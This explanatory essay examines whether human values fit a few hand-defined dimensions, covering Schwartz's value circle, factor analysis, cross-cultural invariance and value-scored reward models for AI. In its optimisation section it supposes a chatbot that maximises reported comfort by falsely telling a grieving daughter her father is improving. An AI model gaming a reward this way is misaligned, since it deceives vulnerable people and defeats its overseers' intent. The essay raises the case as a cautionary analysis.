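# Can human values be represented in a few hand-defined dimensions?

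## What does it mean to represent values in a space?

A value space is a set of coordinates that gives a person, an action or an AI model's answer a position according to the values it expresses. Psychologists have built such spaces for decades. The best known is Shalom Schwartz's, which arranges ten basic values, including security, benevolence and achievement, in a circle of compatible and conflicting motives. Artificial intelligence researchers have used the same coordinates to measure what language models, the programs behind chatbots, appear to value, and to steer their answers. These dimensions are hand-defined, meaning that people chose and named them in advance. How well a few of them can represent human values depends on what they are used for and on how a person or program turns each situation into numbers.

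### A nurse's lie in three numbers

Suppose a dying man's daughter asks a nurse whether he will survive, and the nurse, who knows he won't, says he may well. An ethics committee scores this answer from −1 to +1 on honesty, compassion and respect for the family's right to decide for itself, giving (−0.9, 0.7, −0.5). That list is a value vector, the answer's position in a three-dimensional value space. The committee scores telling her the truth as (1.0, −0.3, 0.6). These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones.

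To compare the two answers, the committee multiplies each score by a weight for how much that value matters, then adds the results. With equal weights of 1, the lie totals −0.7 and the truth 1.3. If compassion has weight *w* and the other two values keep weight 1, the lie totals −1.4 + 0.7*w* and the truth 1.6 − 0.3*w*, so the lie has the higher total only when compassion counts for more than three times as much as each of the others.

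The 0.7 came from the committee's assumption that the lie comforts. Many nurses assume this too. In *White lie during patient care*, Nikbakht Nasrabadi, Joolaee and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 hospital nurses in Tehran, who described such lies as a way to protect hope and soften shock. One nurse described phoning relatives after a patient died and saying only that the patient was not in good condition and that they should come quickly. Relatives can see it differently. In *Communicating prognostic uncertainty in potential end-of-life contexts*, family members who hadn't been told that the patient might die spoke of "false hope", and several kept wondering whether a mistake had caused the death. Nikbakht Nasrabadi and colleagues also cite a survey in which 166 of 179 surrogates, the people who speak for a patient, rejected the idea of keeping up hope by avoiding talk of prognosis.

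Suppose the committee reads this and lowers the lie's compassion score from 0.7 to −0.2. For the lie to win, compassion must now count for thirty times as much as each of the other values, where three times was enough before. The dimensions and the scoring rule are the same. The only change is in the encoder, which is the rule, person or model that turns a situation described in words into coordinates. In this example, most of the moral judgment happens in the encoder and very little in the weighted sum.

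*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in which the language model GPT-4 listed the values that bear on 31,000 human-written situations and labeled each value as supporting or opposing the action. In "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", a case much like the nurse's, honesty counts against the lie, the friend's well-being counts in favor of it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. GPT-4 listed about three values per situation on average, but 4,200 different names across all situations, probably counting near-synonyms separately. So a few coordinates may be enough for any one case, but the right ones change from case to case, and the encoder again has to pick them.

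### How far encoders agree

Two encoders can assign different values to the same text. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people read each of 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. They chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. Twenty language models given the same task matched the reference label 68.3% of the time and had it among their first three guesses 89.2% of the time. The figures would probably be lower on ordinary writing, because these texts were fairly easy: the team kept only those on which two other models agreed.

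Part of the trouble is that annotators had to choose a single value. A value vector can instead score the nurse's lie on every value, and people agree more when they face that easier question. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 between two annotators on which Schwartz values are present in a text, and 0.81 once they also marked the text's stance towards each value. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and the forced choice in the Russian study gave 0.58. Agreement is lower on longer and looser material. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts read 12 open-ended interviews for their most prominent Schwartz values and reached only 0.389 on a similar scale.

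Having a model do the labelling doesn't settle such disputes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text labelling in general, not just values. In its more reliable studies, the agreement of 13 models with a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the other annotators. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the text or the labelling instructions, and a better model would not remove it.

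### Coordinates that nobody named

Language models have another kind of value space, which is learned in training rather than defined by hand. A model first splits a text into words or parts of words and replaces each piece with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts these numbers so that pieces that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Each layer of the model then recalculates the lists based on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different list after "river" than after "savings". The lists that the layers compute are called activations.

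Given the story of the nurse, the model produces thousands of such numbers, none of which is labeled "honesty". This is a learned representation, meaning that training on data determined what the coordinates respond to, and researchers have to work out afterwards what, if anything, they mean. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many coordinates, rather than to a single coordinate. A weighted sum of the activations then gives the strength of the concept as a single number.

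Labelled scores are easier to challenge. A daughter who thinks the lie was cruel can dispute "compassion: 0.7" with the committee. She wouldn't know which number to dispute in a list of several thousand unlabelled ones, even if that list kept details of her situation that the three scores lost.

### Four things called "dimension"

People who argue over whether values are "low-dimensional" often mean different things by the term. The simplest meaning is the number of coordinates. The committee used three, and Schwartz's theory has ten.

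A second is description length, the amount of information needed to state something in full. The committee's three scores take a few bytes to write down, but a full statement of how to score any conversation on any ward would have to spell out what counts as a lie, what comforts people and when comfort turns into manipulation. The length of that statement is the encoder's description length, and it can be huge even when the encoder outputs only a few numbers.

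Psychologists often want to know a third thing, the number of ways in which people differ. They ask many people questions and look for patterns in how the answers vary. A value that everybody holds equally strongly produces no variation, so this method finds no dimension for it. For example, if all the nurses on a ward condemn lying to patients for money equally strongly, a survey of them will not produce a dimension for that value, and an artificial nurse built only from the survey's dimensions might tell such lies.

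Finally, there is the width of the model space from which researchers read a concept. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution squeezed motivation through a few narrow channels. It quotes work on a preference model with 2,048 directions, in which most of the best-performing directions are among the first forty. The number 2,048 comes from the model's design and is not an estimate of how many values people have.

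The comments under that post show how two of these meanings can be confused. One commenter noted that one or a few directions inside a language model can control bad behaviour across many unrelated topics, and took this as evidence that values are low-dimensional. Another replied that models probably have only one or a few directions for "elephant" as well, and that nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. A 16-bit number can record how strongly a concept such as "elephant" or "goodness" applies, at one of 65,536 levels, but it is useful only to a reader who already has the concept, because it carries no information about what the concept means.

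The first commenter largely accepted this but proposed an upper limit on the size of the description. Some models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) hold a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else they represent, the commenter argued, so at one byte per parameter the approximation fits into 8 gigabytes. This is a fair argument against the view that the description must be endless. But 8 gigabytes is still vastly more than the two bytes of a single score, and the limit depends on what counts as a "decent" approximation.

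### Why one number can be enough

A single coordinate can be enough to represent a person's whole ranking of a set of options, so having few coordinates is not in itself the problem. A theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954 gives conditions for this. Suppose the person's preferences are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent), transitive (if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C) and continuous (tiny changes to the options do not suddenly reverse a clear preference). Then, under mild technical conditions on the set of options, every option can be given one number so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If the nurse's preferences over everything she might say to the daughter meet these conditions, a single coordinate reproduces her whole ranking.

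The conditions exclude some people. Someone who gives honesty absolute priority, so that no amount of comfort makes up for the slightest loss of it, has what economists call lexicographic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* gives these as Debreu's example of preferences that no standard utility function can represent. This is because, if honesty and comfort both vary smoothly, each level of honesty needs its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of comfort, and there are more levels of honesty than the line has separate stretches. Completeness is also a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. A nurse, for example, may have no view on which of two bad answers is worse.

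The theorem leaves open how long the rule that assigns the numbers would be when written down. The complexity-of-value thesis is about this length. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, states the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. According to the thesis, an AI that had to do right without ever consulting humans again would need preferences containing a large amount of data, and there is "no simple and non-meta solution". Yudkowsky explains in a comment on Arbital's *Complexity of value* that a "meta" solution adds a level of indirection, such as a system that learns values from labelled examples and asks when it meets an ambiguity. The thesis therefore rules out a short hard-coded goal but not a short recipe for learning a long one.

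Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These are hard to reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful machine designed only to maximise happiness would drop freedom as soon as it found a more efficient way to produce happiness. Even a single item on the list takes a long description. An AI asked for "worthwhile happiness" might propose a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then, after correction, a person in a convincing simulation. Each further correction adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones.

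The case that human values can't be compressed rests partly on a counting argument. Most long strings of data have no shorter description, so we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail. But that holds for strings picked at random, and human values were shaped by evolution and upbringing, so the argument is weaker than it first seems. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what makes a value judgment correct. He also concedes that a short program might in principle find human values by re-running evolution, so he limits the claim to methods that people could acceptably use. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older wiki entry, allows that the morally relevant values might form a manageable subset. It treats fragility of value, the idea that losing a small part of the description can ruin the result, as a separate thesis.

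For hand-defined dimensions, it is enough to make the weaker claim that a score depends on knowledge it doesn't contain. "Compassion: 0.7" is a short message because the committee already knows what compassion is, and anyone who wants a machine to produce the score has to supply that knowledge. This is compatible with Debreu's result, because a ranking can be represented by one number per option and still take an enormous program to compute.

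### Four tests of faithfulness

We can conclude little from the fact that a value space has few coordinates, so we have to judge whether to trust it by what it does. We call it faithful if it passes four tests: prediction, ranking, distinction and optimisation.

To pass the prediction test, the coordinates must let someone forecast people's judgments of new cases. *Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2021) studies when people accept a lie. In one of its experiments, described by Chicago Booth, Levine's business school, an employee asks a manager for news, and the manager knows that the employee is on the list for dismissal. Just under 23% of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. The share rose to 52% when they learned that the employee was getting married the next day. An encoder that gives both lies the same scores cannot predict that increase, whatever weights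 the scores are given.

A value space ranks the options correctly if its scores put them in the same order as people do. The nurse's third option is to say that the father is gravely ill and that the daughter should come tonight. A value space might predict people's approval of all three answers to within a few points and still swap the top two, and the swap matters more than the small errors to anyone who has to choose what to say.

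A space fails to distinguish two values when it puts them in the same place. Schwartz defines universalism as concern for all people and nature, and benevolence as concern for those close to oneself. Chetvergov and colleagues found that models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the texts that expressed universalism, and made the reverse mistake in only 2.9%. In their example, the wrong label turns a demand for equal access into a story about charitable care.

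The test of optimisation is whether the space remains a safe guide when a system searches for whatever scores highest. People can check the other three tests on options somebody has already thought of, but a search may find answers no nurse would give. Suppose a hospital trains a chatbot to maximise the comfort that relatives report after each conversation. Reported comfort may track kindness fairly well among the things nurses ordinarily say. But the chatbot can choose from a wider range of answers, and it could score best by telling the daughter, on the morning her father dies, that he is improving.

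## Where do the standard value dimensions come from, and how much do they capture?

The committee in the nurse's case could choose its three values in a meeting. Psychologists draw on surveys, but someone still has to write the questions, decide how many groups the answers fall into and name each group. Schwartz's theory deserves the closest look because researchers use it most. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of cross-cultural research, counted 34 articles that used it and ten that used Moral Foundations Theory.

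### From answers to dimensions

A values questionnaire consists of short questions or statements, called items. Schwartz's current questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) quotes the item "It is important to her to care for nature". The items never use the word "values", because many people have never put their values into words.

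Some respondents give high marks to nearly everything. To correct for this, researchers often subtract each person's average from each answer, so someone who averages 4.2 and gives the nature item a 5 gets +0.8. The corrected score shows how much that person values nature relative to other things, but it can't distinguish someone who values everything intensely from someone who values everything mildly.

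The next step is to correlate every item with every other item across all respondents. With 57 items, this gives 1,596 correlations, each between −1 and 1. Two items correlate positively if people who give one a high mark tend to give the other a high mark too.

Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations by a few unseen quantities, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's answer to an item is

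*x* = *τ* + *λf* + *e*

where *f* is the person's position on the factor and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the item responds to it. The intercept *τ* is the answer to expect from someone whose position is zero, and *e* is everything else that affected the answer. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and two items have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. When Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, analysed an earlier version of the questionnaire, two of the nature items had loadings of 0.724 and 0.744. The shared factor therefore predicts a correlation of about 0.54 between them.

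In exploratory factor analysis, a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. The researcher has to choose how many factors to keep, since an extra factor nearly always improves the fit. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones.

Multidimensional scaling turns the same correlations into a map. Each item is a point, and the program moves the points until items with high correlations are close together and items with low or negative correlations are far apart. Rotating the map doesn't change the distances, so the researcher has to choose the axes. The researcher also has to choose the borders between one value and the next. Psychologists have described Schwartz's circle using several pairs of opposites, including openness to change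 versus conservation, and personal versus social focus.

### Ten values, then nineteen

Schwartz derived his ten values from theory rather than from a factor analysis. He started with three requirements that he thought people in every society must meet: their biological needs, the coordination of their dealings with one another, and the survival and welfare of their groups. He derived goals from these requirements that people everywhere should recognise, then used surveys to check whether respondents told them apart. His original questionnaire asked people to rate abstract values, such as "social justice" and "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their lives.

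The ten values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In Schwartz's view, the motives behind them blend into one another around the circle, like the colours on a colour wheel. A person can pursue neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, in a single action, but opposite values, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict.

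If the circle is continuous, it doesn't have to be divided into ten values. Schwartz acknowledged this in 1992, when he wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and might be replaced by a better one. For the 2012 paper, the team looked for gaps and clusters in maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and divided the circle more finely, into 19 values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance of those who are different. They also added two new values, humility and face (guarding one's public image), in gaps between the old ones.

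Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. The team kept benevolence–dependability (being someone friends and family can rely on), though they conceded that there was little earlier evidence for it as a separate value. They also concluded that health is probably another value, because the position of the health item on the map changed from one sample to the next. But its meaning seemed to vary too much between cultures, and health is not among the 19.

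Honesty has no coordinate of its own either. In the original survey, "honest" is one of the items that count towards benevolence, along with "helpful" and "forgiving". A benevolence score therefore adds honesty and kindness together, so it can't keep them distinct when scoring the nurse's two answers, where they conflict. Schwartz may well be right that honest people tend to be kind, which would make one coordinate enough for comparing people. The 2012 questionnaire omits the honesty item, and the closest remaining item is dependability.

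### Does the circle hold?

The 2012 study tested whether people distinguish all 19 values, using 6,059 respondents, most of them students, in 15 samples from ten countries. Its initial model, with 57 items on 19 factors, had a fit index of 0.869 for the samples that used the six-point scale, below the usual standard of 0.90. After the team dropped nine items and moved one to a different value, the index rose to 0.915. Choosing items after seeing the data inflates the fit, so this result needed a check on new data. The maps gave some independent support, since an average of 17.8 of the 19 values had their own region in each sample.

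The order of values around the circle mostly matched Schwartz's prediction, except that universalism and benevolence had swapped places in all 15 samples. Schwartz had expected universalism to lie next to self-direction and benevolence to lie closer to conformity. He and his colleagues had no definitive explanation, but they suggested that protecting nature had become a social norm, which would move universalism closer to conformity.

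Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the predicted order of the values on new data from 53,472 respondents, using a revised questionnaire. On the map for all the groups combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly that order. But the prediction had already been corrected to match the 2012 data, which put benevolence next to self-direction. The result confirms the corrected order with new people, though Schwartz's original prediction about these neighbours was still wrong.

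The separate maps of all 49 groups agreed with the combined map along the horizontal axis. Along the vertical axis, 40 agreed and three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) clearly did not. The questionnaire measured some values poorly. The three items for humility were consistent enough with one another to meet a modest standard of reliability in only four groups, and the items for personal security met it in only 16. Respondents also had trouble separating achievement, power over people and power through wealth. The model for these three values met all the standards of fit in only 22 groups. It fitted worse in less developed countries, perhaps because people under economic pressure have less use for fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Chinese version of the questionnaire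 measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.

*Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) reported a less favourable result after pooling 318 correlation tables covering 251,239 people. The tables differed so much that the team first sorted them into eight clusters. The ten values formed a good circle in three clusters and clearly failed to in two, where openness and self-interest bunched together on one side and tradition, security and concern for others on the other. One of these two clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey, a large survey that European countries repeat every two years.

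Steinmetz and colleagues also warn that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles, and the 2021 study relies on scaling for its evidence about the order of the values. Its factor analyses examined each quarter of the circle separately, so they could show that neighbouring values differ but couldn't test whether opposite values conflict. However, the pooled studies used older questionnaires, and Schwartz and Cieciuch found much closer agreement between groups with the new one.

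The prediction about opposed values did worst. If the circle were perfect in the strictest sense, the correlation between two values would be the cosine of the angle between them. Values a quarter-turn apart would correlate at 0 and opposite values at −1, and two numbers per person would be enough to recover that person's standing on all 19 values. In the three clusters with a good circle, the estimated correlations between opposite values were −0.20, −0.11 and 0.04. Part of the shortfall probably comes from people who agree with everything, which pushes all correlations upwards. Even so, someone's power score is a very weak predictor of their universalism score. Schwartz claimed only that opposite values have conflicting goals, not that they correlate at −1. The circle summarizes any one person's values poorly and is best read as a map of which values go together.

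### How much the scores explain

The 2012 map accounts for 96% of the "dispersion" in its data. This figure describes how well distances on the map match the ordering of the relations among 48 items. It doesn't measure how much of the variation in people's answers the map's two dimensions explain.

The square of an item's loading is roughly the share of the variation in its answers that the factor explains. For the six-point scale, this share ranges from 15% for an item on independent thought to 69% for one on nature. The rest of the variation comes from chance, people's answering habits, and each item's particular wording.

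A harder test is whether the scores predict something outside the questionnaire. Schwartz and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that "it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money". The relevant values from the original ten explained 14.3% of the variation in the answers, and the relevant ones from the 19 explained 16.5%, which still left more than four-fifths unexplained.

Broad values can also hide differences between their parts. In an Italian sample, universalism as a whole was only weakly related to age (a correlation of 0.09). In a second, similar Italian sample, the team measured its three parts separately. Older people cared more about nature (0.26) and justice for all (0.17), but less about tolerance (−0.13). The parts of security also differ. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences,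 but the value they placed on their own safety did not predict this view.

Behaviour is harder to predict from values than opinion is. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour, and hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related. Social pressure may partly explain the marginal relationships, because people often help a colleague or follow a rule whether or not they care much about doing so.

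Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the usual relation between values and behaviour as weak to moderate. By the usual convention in psychology, that means correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, so a value explains about 1% to 9% of the variation in a behaviour. They propose that the relation is stronger among people who consider a value very important. If they are right, a single correlation for the whole population understates how well a value predicts the behaviour of those people and overstates it for everyone else. Either way, a nurse's benevolence score is weak evidence of what she will tell the daughter.

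### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

Suppose nurses in two countries care equally about nature, but people in one country rate every item half a point lower because they consider it rude to make strong claims about themselves. Those nurses' average score for nature will also be half a point lower, which a reader could mistake for a difference in values. Measurement invariance rules out this mistake. It means that people with the same position on a factor give the same answers, on average, whichever group they belong to.

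Researchers test for it in three stages, which follow from the earlier equation for an answer. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings (*λ*), so that the same increase in the value changes the answer by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare how values relate to age or voting in different countries. They can safely compare the groups' averages only if there is also scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts (*τ*). The two countries in the example have equal loadings but different intercepts.

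Schwartz's questionnaires usually pass the second, metric stage but fail the third, which requires equal intercepts. In the 49 groups, the fit index for universalism, benevolence and humility fell from 0.953 at the configural stage to 0.947 at the metric stage, within the permitted drop of 0.01, but then to 0.877 at the third stage. None of the four quarters of the circle passed the third stage across all the groups, and the quarter with power and achievement had problems even at the metric stage. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore published no norms for comparing country averages, though they note that smaller sets of similar countries might pass.

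The European Social Survey uses a short version of the questionnaire, with only 21 items, that does worse. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that studies using this version could separate only seven of the ten values and had to merge some neighbouring values. Those seven passed the metric test but not the scalar one. A ranking of European countries by how much their people value security may therefore partly reflect differences in how people answer questionnaires.

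### Dimensions for countries

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel map whole countries on two axes, using data from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in many countries since 1981. Inglehart and Wayne Baker set out the method in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000). They averaged the answers to ten survey items within each of 65 societies and ran a factor analysis on the averages.

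One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Its items cover the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Its items cover happiness, trust in other people, homosexuality, signing petitions, and whether economic and physical security should come before having a say. The first axis explained 44% of the differences between societies on the ten items, and the second explained 26%.

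This total of 70% is much higher than anything reported for individuals, largely because it is based on country averages. People within a country differ for many personal reasons, and these differences mostly cancel out in an average over a thousand respondents. Two items can therefore correlate strongly across countries even if they barely correlate among people in the same country. The 70% also refers only to the ten items in the analysis, which Inglehart and Baker chose partly because they had appeared in the same form in earlier rounds of the survey.

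The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had used a similar method in *Culture's Consequences* (1980), with surveys of IBM employees in 40 countries. His factor analysis of 32 items, again averaged by country, gave three factors that together explained 49% of the variation. One mixed individualism with power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. Hofstede split it in two because he thought the ideas were different. With the other two factors, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance, this made four dimensions. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence.

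Hofstede insisted that his dimensions describe countries and not the people in them, and later research supports this caution. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (2016), Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies that used his framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Knowing that a nurse is Dutch or Japanese therefore tells us only a little about her values. Schwartz's data also show that countries share priorities, with benevolence ranking near the top and power at the bottom in most of the 49 groups.

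The map of countries led to a dispute about invariance. In 2016 José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey indices with confirmatory factor analysis. They found that the items did not correlate with each other in the same way in different countries, and concluded that the scores were not comparable. Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that this was the wrong test. They argued that items can fail to correlate among individuals and still produce country averages that correlate strongly with other things, such as how democratic a country is. In their view, an index is valid if it has those outside correlations.

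The reply has some force for comparing countries, since an index that was only noise would not correlate so closely with democracy. But the correlation doesn't establish that the index measures the same value everywhere, because wealth or education could also produce it. And if the items need not go together within a person, as the reply assumes, the index shouldn't be used to score a person or a language model that answers the same ten questions.

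### Dimensions for moral judgment

Moral Foundations Theory is narrower than Schwartz's theory because it concerns what people regard as right and wrong. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues drew on anthropology and evolutionary psychology to propose five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People who take their questionnaire report how relevant different considerations are to their moral judgments and whether they agree with various moral statements. Like Schwartz, Haidt and his colleagues derived their list from theory and then used factor analysis to check it.

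Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested a short form of the questionnaire in 27 countries in 2020 and found poor support for the five factors. Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues published a replacement in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists study most.) The new questionnaire has 36 items and six foundations. It splits fairness into equality, the view that everyone should get the same amount, and proportionality, the view that rewards should match contributions, because people who hold one view often don't hold the other.

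The new version was more reliable than the old one and predicted other attitudes better. To compare populations, the team used alignment, which allows some loadings and intercepts to differ between groups. This is a reasonable compromise, but it guarantees less comparability than full scalar invariance would. The relations among the foundations also varied across cultures, so no single description of those relations fits every population.

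Under the old questionnaire, a socialist and a libertarian could both score high on fairness and disagree about nearly every question of who should get what. Splitting fairness in two made it possible to tell them apart, but only because someone had suspected that fairness was two things and written items for both. Factor analysis can only separate ideas that the items already touch on, so a value that nobody asks about will not appear as a factor, however many people answer.

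### Motives across people, choices in a case

Schwartz defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance", that guide people's lives. He deliberately leaves the situation out of his survey items. Respondents judge whether a person who cares about nature is like them, without being told what they would have to give up for nature on a particular day. This lets researchers compare people who face quite different choices, such as a nurse in Tehran and a teacher in Warsaw.

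It also means that the questionnaire has no encoder for actions. Two nurses could answer all 57 items identically, yet one could lie to the daughter and the other tell her the truth, because they disagree about whether a hopeful lie is kind. Schwartz expects action to depend on trade-offs among the values relevant to a situation, but his theory doesn't specify which values those are or how far each option serves them. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts such as power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as near-universal, but he doesn't say which value should take priority or how much of one would make up for a loss of the other.

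## What do AI systems built on fixed value dimensions achieve?

Scoring the nurse's lie on Schwartz's ten values requires an encoder that can process text, and language models can do this cheaply. Researchers now use them to score chatbots' answers on fixed value dimensions, compare models with people, and steer models towards chosen values.

The case for fixed dimensions is mostly practical. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two chatbots for talking with patients' relatives. It can't compare their activations, because a number from one chatbot has no counterpart in the other, but it can compare their scores on ten named values. If one chatbot scores lower on benevolence, the ethics committee can look up the answers that lowered its score. If the committee wants more benevolence, it can change one setting, and a family that prefers to hear bad news gradually can change another. The ten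 scores don't have to be complete to be useful in these ways, just as a blood pressure reading is useful to doctors even though it is only two numbers.

### From an answer to a target

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) was an early proposal to score every chatbot answer on Schwartz's ten values. Developers at the time mostly trained chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, and in practice they often spelled this out as a list of known risks, such as insults or privacy breaches. The team argued that such lists leave the underlying goal unclear, need rebuilding whenever a new risk appears, and don't explain why an answer is bad.

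The dataset has 2,500 questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers, with two model answers to each. GPT-4 labelled every answer on 58 specific items that belong to the ten values, giving +1 if the answer clearly supports an item, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no obvious connection. It did this five times with different instructions, and the majority label was used. When the five runs did not agree enough, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology chose the label.

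One question is how much hitmen cost. The first answer warns that hiring one is illegal and offers help to anyone in danger, so it scores +1 on conformity, security and benevolence. The second quotes prices. It scores +1 on achievement, because it completes the task, and −1 on conformity and security.

To steer a model, developers choose a target vector and reward answers that land close to it. Suppose the target for the four values in this example is (0, 1, 1, 1), in the order achievement, conformity, security, benevolence. The first answer matches the target exactly, while the second, at (1, −1, −1, 0), is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or about 3.2, away, so training favours the first. Yao and colleagues suggest that the target could come from experts, a survey of a country, or a user's own questionnaire. The last two need an extra step, because a questionnaire measures how important security is to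 someone, while the label records whether an answer promotes it. A person who cares a lot about security may not want every answer to be about safety.

When the team mapped 500 answers in two dimensions, most of the safe ones fell in a different area from the unsafe ones. The team also scored an example of workplace manipulation, a risk that existing lists had left out. This illustrates the advantage of general values over a list of risks, but one example isn't enough to tell how many new risks the scores would catch.

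The team then trained smaller models to do the labelling. The best one was right 83.2% of the time on average, but it scored 94.4% on stimulation and only 63.0% on benevolence. Stimulation rarely came up in the dataset, so a model that always answered "no connection" would probably do well on it. Benevolence came up often, and the hospital would care most about that score.

### How strongly an answer expresses a value

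With three possible labels, a mildly kind answer and an extremely kind one get the same benevolence score. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) set out to measure a value's strength as well as its direction.

The team first turned each of four theories (Schwartz's values, Moral Foundations Theory, a list of duties and a list of rights) into a tree, with broad values at the top and more specific ones below. Seven language models voted on which branch a text belonged to, then on which smaller branch, and people settled the unresolved cases. The team used the results to train an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts sharing more of their path through the tree get more similar lists. They linked the four trees with 274 shared concepts, such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom.

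The obvious way to measure strength is to ask a language model for a rating from −10 to +10. This turned out to be unreliable. For 48% of texts, the models disagreed about whether the rating should be positive or negative. The team therefore asked models to compare texts instead, usually two at a time, and to choose the one that expressed the value more strongly. They then calculated a strength *θ* for each text that best explained the comparisons. For two texts A and B, the formula is

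P(A ranks above B) = *e*^*θ*(A) / (*e*^*θ*(A) + *e*^*θ*(B))

If A's strength is 1 greater than B's, A should win about 73% of comparisons, and if it is 2 greater, about 88%. The team rescaled the strengths to run from −10 to +10. They score a new answer by ranking it against texts with known strengths.

Ranking lowered the share of texts with conflicting signs from 48% to 29%. It matched human labels about which of two texts was stronger 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.4% for ratings. This is a clear improvement, but the encoder is still too unreliable for fine adjustments because it gives conflicting directions for a value in more than a quarter of texts.

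Users could easily miss that strengths on the scale aren't directly comparable across values. Kim and colleagues calculate them separately for each value, so +6 on security means "strong, compared with other texts scored for security". An answer with +6 on both security and benevolence doesn't necessarily give them equal weight. The ethics committee's weighted sum requires a rate for trading one value against another, which these scores don't provide. The scale also covers only the broad values, which the team kept because people can interpret them, so users can't set the finer distinctions in the hierarchy.

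The team then told ten models which values to express and how strongly. Equal steps up and down the scale did not produce equal changes in the answers. When the instructions combined several values, a strongly set value tended to dominate, so a relative who asks for a lot of security and a moderate amount of self-direction may get an answer that is almost entirely about security. The profiles still carry information about people. Giving the model Phi-4 a value profile raised its accuracy from 44.5% to 57.4% in the religion category of OpinionQA, a benchmark built from opinion surveys.

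### Rewards with named parts

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Most reward models give each answer a single number. Others score a fixed set of attributes and combine the scores with a weighted sum, as the ethics committee does. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, contains human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

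Suppose a short answer gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and a long one gets 4 for both. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, the short answer wins by 2.6 to 2.4. If the weight on verbosity is −0.2, the long answer wins by 3.2 to 2.8. A developer can see how much verbosity lowers the score and change the weight. A reward model with a single output may also favour long answers, but nobody can tell that from its score.

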